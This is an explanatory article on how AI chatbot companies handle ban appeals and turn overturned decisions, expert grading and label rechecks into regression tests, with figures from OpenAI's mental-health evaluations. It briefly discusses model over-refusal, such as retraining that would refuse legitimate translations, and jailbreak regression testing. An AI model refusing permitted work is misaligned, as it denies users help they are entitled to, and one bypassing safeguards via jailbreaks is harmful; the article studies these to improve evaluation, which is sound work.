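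Many users who win get less than that. The centre takes 65 days on average, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have carried out its decisions. In more than 1,000 cases from three campaign groups, mostly about hate speech that platforms had left up, the centre knew of only a handful where the platform had acted on its ruling. A default decision is even easier for a platform to ignore, because no outside reviewer has found that the platform made a mistake.

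A similar body for chatbots could avoid part of this problem. A banned user who can still download their data could send the disputed conversation themselves, so the company couldn't block a review by withholding it. The body would need to check that the user hadn't edited the text, for example by comparing it with a digital fingerprint the company created when it imposed the ban. It would also need strict privacy rules, because it would read conversations that were never public. But if the company restricted the download because of the alleged violation, the user would again depend on the company for the evidence.

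## How do decisions and appeals change later tests?

A successful appeal corrects one user's account, but it protects other users only if the company finds the cause of the mistake, fixes it and keeps the case as a regression test. Although OpenAI publishes results from tests built on conversations its models handled badly, there is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic builds tests from successful appeals.

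### Following one overturned ban

The nurse got her account back after sending slides from her overdose training session. The company now has to find out why it suspended her, because each possible cause needs a different fix.

| Possible cause | What it would look like in her case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | It scored her question as a threat to a named person, though she named nobody | Retrain it or change its threshold |
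| Reviewer | A panel member overlooked the ward rotas that supported her claim | Train the reviewer or change what the screen shows |
| Rubric | It has a question about intent to harm but no guidance for evidence that fits two explanations | Rewrite the question and add examples |
| Policy | It allows a suspension on a two-to-one vote without asking the user for evidence | Change the rule |

Mistaken suspensions can also come from a technical fault, as OpenAI's did in June 2026. The test should then cover the account software, because nobody misjudged a conversation.

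In the nurse's case, the rubric and the policy were probably at fault. It was right to flag a question about a fatal dose, and the reviewers had read the whole file. But they did not have the slides, and no rule required them to ask for such material.

This makes the label hard to correct. If an engineer relabels the original file as "acceptable", a classifier trained on it may learn that an interest in fatal doses and blood tests is harmless. A better label for that file is "unclear, ask the user", and the file with the slides can be labeled "acceptable". The company also has to replace every copy of the old label, including those in training data, practice cases for reviewers and the record of violations on her account.

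Next, the engineer removes her name, her hospital and the colleagues listed in the rotas. Inventing replacements for these details works better than deleting the rotas, because the rotas are part of the evidence supporting her. Removing details can also spoil a test. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that its process for hiding personal data caused software to wrongly flag models for making up facts.

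A test built from one stored conversation mostly shows how the AI handles that exact wording, so a tester writes variants that change one detail at a time. For example, the user might be a vet, write in Spanish or never mention a job. Some changes should reverse the right answer, such as the user adding that her husband mustn't taste the drug. A panel should set the expected result for each variant, because the tester may be wrong about which details matter.

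The finished regression test has an expected result for each part of the system. The classifier should flag the chat, the model should give its careful answer instead of refusing, and the panel should ask for evidence before suspending anyone. Software can check the first two after every change, and it should run the model many times because answers vary. If the model fails one time in ten, a single run will usually miss the problem, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of exposing at least one failure. Testing the panel requires people, so the company might give the case to new reviewers every few months.

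### Why a fix needs two kinds of test

The quickest fix would be to stop suspending users who say they work in healthcare. The nurse's case would then pass, but a poisoner could also avoid suspension by claiming to be a nurse.

In this invented example, the company tries two fixes on 400 harmless cases and 100 harmful ones, all involving questions about dangerous doses.

| Rule | Harmless users suspended, out of 400 | Harmful users caught, out of 100 |
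|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 60 | 80 |
| Exempt anyone who claims a healthcare job | 12 | 45 |
| Ask for evidence after a split vote | 24 | 76 |

A company that counted only false positives would choose the exemption, which spares 48 harmless users but lets 35 more harmful ones keep their accounts. Asking for evidence spares 36 harmless users and lets only four more harmful ones keep theirs. Testing that option would take a lot of work, because three reviewers spending five minutes each on 500 cases would need 125 hours in total, and testers would have to invent the users' replies.

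OpenAI tests whether its models answer harmful requests unsafely and whether they refuse harmless ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model does better on both than its predecessors. When OpenAI added safety summaries to ChatGPT in May 2026, it also checked ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. None of these tests covers decisions to ban people.

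### OpenAI's work with 170 mental health experts

The fullest published example of expert judgement changing later tests is OpenAI's October 2025 update, which didn't start with appeals. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then used the guides to train the model and measure its progress.

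The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an attachment that harms someone's relationships or daily life. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AIs, ChatGPT thanks the user but explains that it is meant to add to the good things people offer, not replace them.

The experts graded more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. OpenAI estimated the widely quoted 65–80% fall in undesired replies from live traffic, not from the experts' grades.

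| Area | Clinicians' grades: fall in undesired replies | Automated test: replies that passed | Live traffic: estimated fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | 50% before, 97% after | About 80% |

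The columns also use different baselines. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

Only the clinicians' figures rest directly on human grades, and they may understate the improvement. Suppose each clinician misgrades 15% of replies at random, which would make two of them agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 10%, they would record a fall from 43% to 22%, so a 75% reduction would appear as a 49% reduction. This assumes that the clinicians disagreed only because of random errors, but some of them may have had different ideas of a good reply.

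The automated results probably overstate the new model's improvement, because OpenAI built those tests around its existing models' failures. If two equally good models each failed a different 10% of conversations, the first would score near 0% and the second near 100% on a test made only of the first model's failures. OpenAI also graded the model against the same guides it had used in training, so a mistake in a guide could raise the score.

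Live traffic is closest to what users experience, but relevant conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the result. It also reported only the percentage fall in bad replies, not the share that were bad before or after. All three methods found an improvement in every area, so the replies very likely got better, but the size of the change is uncertain.

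### Did the improvement last?

The next model did slightly worse on the new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports that the default chat model's pass rate fell from 94.4% to 88.3% on mental health and from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance. Early measurements from live use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

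OpenAI explains that the two methods measure different things. The stored conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long and seeded with bad replies from older models. Live measurements include the ordinary conversations that the stored set leaves out.

OpenAI later added tests in which a simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies, and every reply counts towards the score. It announced this approach in February in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By August, the self-harm version had shown another decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 96.7% of replies from ChatGPT's previous default model complied with policy, compared with 90.1% from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of failing replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

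OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on live users. It released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed. The live result is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to detect a rare problem. In a hypothetical trial with a million messages per model, perhaps 500 would involve suicidal thoughts. If the old model failed on five of these (1%) and the new one on ten (2%), the difference could easily be due to chance.

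The tests keep changing, so these scores don't form a single trend line. The October 2025 model scored 92.6% on mental health in its own report and 94.4% in the report published the following month. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different reports, and it reruns older models so readers can compare them within one table. In OpenAI's September 2026 report, GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety tests.

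Outsiders can now run one of the newer tests, an open benchmark called MentalHealthBench. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, and it also covers everyday problems such as a difficult relationship, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI included it in its October reports on new models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

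### When the standard itself is wrong

A low score can mean the test is faulty. On OpenAI's hate test, the pass rate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Retraining the model to pass would have made it refuse legitimate translations.

Companies have a stronger reason to investigate a disappointing score than a flattering one. If they correct only the labels that count against their models, scores will rise even when the models haven't changed.

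#### Rechecking old labels

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked labels in two sets of news summaries. The original labels recorded whether each summary contained a hallucination, meaning something the article didn't support. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash label the summaries again, then collected the cases where the two models' labels and the original label didn't all match.

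Two of the researchers then judged all 41 disputed cases in the smaller set of 235 summaries and the first 100 of 242 in the larger set of 1,600. They worked separately at first and agreed on 88% of the cases in the smaller set and 83% in the larger one. Where both models contradicted the original label, the final decision agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in the smaller set and 55 of 63 in the larger one.

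With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on the smaller set rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT's from 86.0% to 90.2%. For the larger set, Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 unchecked cases would turn out like the 100 they had judged. They estimated gains of 3.8 points for Gemini and 2.3 for GPT, but their own counts imply gains of more than 10 points for Gemini and about 6 for GPT, so the estimates are unreliable.

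The more serious problem is that the researchers saw each model's verdict, its reasons and the words it flagged before they judged a case. In the larger set, they accepted all 34 hallucinations that both models had reported and the original labels had not. The models may have been right, since a quoted phrase makes a mistake easy to check. But the reasons may also have persuaded the researchers, as wrong AI advice persuaded some physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. Nobody judged the same cases without the reasons, so the study can't separate the two effects.

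If the two researchers still disagreed after discussion, the final label was the majority of five: one from each researcher, the original label and one from each of the two models. The researchers' labels cancelled out, so the models' label won whenever they agreed with each other.

Checking only disputed cases also favours the models. When both models contradict the old label, correcting it can only raise their scores. Any mistake they both share with the old label goes unchecked. A fairer recheck would include a random sample of undisputed cases and have reviewers record a judgement before they see any model's reasons.

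#### Using experts' reasons to rewrite the rules

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested faster ways to improve instructions for labelling what maths tutors do in online lessons. Two education experts had spent six months developing the instructions, which covered 29 kinds of tutoring move, plus "none". The researchers went back to the first version and tried to improve it more quickly. When they asked experts to label disputed cases, they hid the models' answers.

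Six AI models used that version to label 6,595 tutor remarks. The researchers picked 120 that the models disagreed on, and each expert labelled 60 of them and explained every choice. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the instructions using the experts' labels and explanations. In two other methods, the experts edited changes the model proposed or answered questions it generated about unclear rules.

To compare the versions, the researchers had the six models use each one to label another 4,032 tutor remarks, then checked the models' combined labels against labels the experts had agreed on.

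| Instructions | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Not stated | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by AI alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the AI's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the AI's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

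Editing the AI's changes achieved almost nothing. He and colleagues suggest that without expert guidance, the AI could only guess which side of a disputed boundary was right. A company revising a rubric might therefore do better to collect its panel's reasons in difficult cases from the existing decision records than to ask the panel to approve an AI-written draft.

The experts tried the faster methods after finishing the six-month project, so the three hours didn't replace the 300 hours. They also used the most successful method last, after practicing on the other two. They didn't update the agreed labels as their rules changed, so the final instructions may have scored lower for contradicting older decisions.

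The study covers one project with two experts, and it measured how well AI models followed the instructions. Human reviewers might find the rewritten instructions harder to use. Even with the best version, more than a third of the models' labels were wrong.

### What a test set built from appeals would miss

A successful appeal against a ban can reveal a false positive at most. If Anthropic stored all 42,000 bans it overturned in the first half of 2026, the collection would include many harmless users banned by mistake but no dangerous users it had failed to ban. A system tuned only on those cases would become more lenient.

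The collection would also leave out wrongly banned users who never appealed, and people who gave up after the model refused a reasonable question.

The most serious gap is harmful answers that nobody contests, because these mistakes become tests only if a classifier, an investigator or a random check finds the conversation.

Repeated cases can distort the results too. If 900 of 1,000 stored appeals came from one fault in detecting users' locations, a system could pass 95% of the tests while failing half of the other 100. The company should keep a few examples of each fault and report the results for each fault separately.

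Random samples of bans, unflagged chats and discarded flags can fill some of these gaps.

OpenAI already uses a broad sample to test new models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took conversations representative of recent traffic, removed personal details and had the new model rewrite the last reply. Software then labelled the results and estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break the harassment policy, before other safeguards acted. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The method also can't show how users would have responded to the new replies. Still, the sample includes ordinary conversations that no user would have reported.

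### When scores rise but the system doesn't improve

If a company keeps adjusting a system until it passes the same stored cases, the system may improve only on those cases. The exemption for healthcare workers, for example, would let the system pass the nurse's test without making the company any better at recognising nurses.

Luck can have a similar effect. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a model on 500 stored cases, and each version would pass 90% of such cases in the long run. If their failures are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5% on average. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it will appear to have made progress even though the version is no better than the other 19.

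The main remedy is to keep some cases away from the people and software making the changes. For the nurse's case, one group could write variants for the engineers and another could write a set that the engineers never see. OpenAI did something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. OpenAI also uses regression tests to check that jailbreaks found in earlier testing no longer work.

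An unseen test set gradually loses its value if engineers change the system after every result, so the company needs to limit how often it uses the set and add recent cases. Open benchmarks such as MentalHealthBench have the same weakness, because a developer can train on the published material, even by accident.

Regression tests are still useful after a system passes all of them, because an old mistake can return. But a perfect score shows only that the system handled the stored cases correctly. The company needs new cases to find out how often the system makes mistakes.

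### What do companies disclose about using appeals?

OpenAI says in its report for 2024 that periodic human checks help it fix classifiers that perform poorly, but it doesn't say whether successful appeals lead to new labels, rules or tests.

In the closest confirmed example of complaints being used in later tests, OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, with personal details removed. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per reply. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on such conversations than GPT-5.5 Instant. An AI judge with web access graded the replies.

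In its figures on bans and appeals, Anthropic doesn't mention using reversals in tests, though it has tested models on conversations users shared through its feedback button. Either company may test with reversals privately. They could show this without exposing any user's conversation by publishing how many reversals came from a classifier, a rubric, a reviewer, a policy or a technical fault, and how many led to a change.
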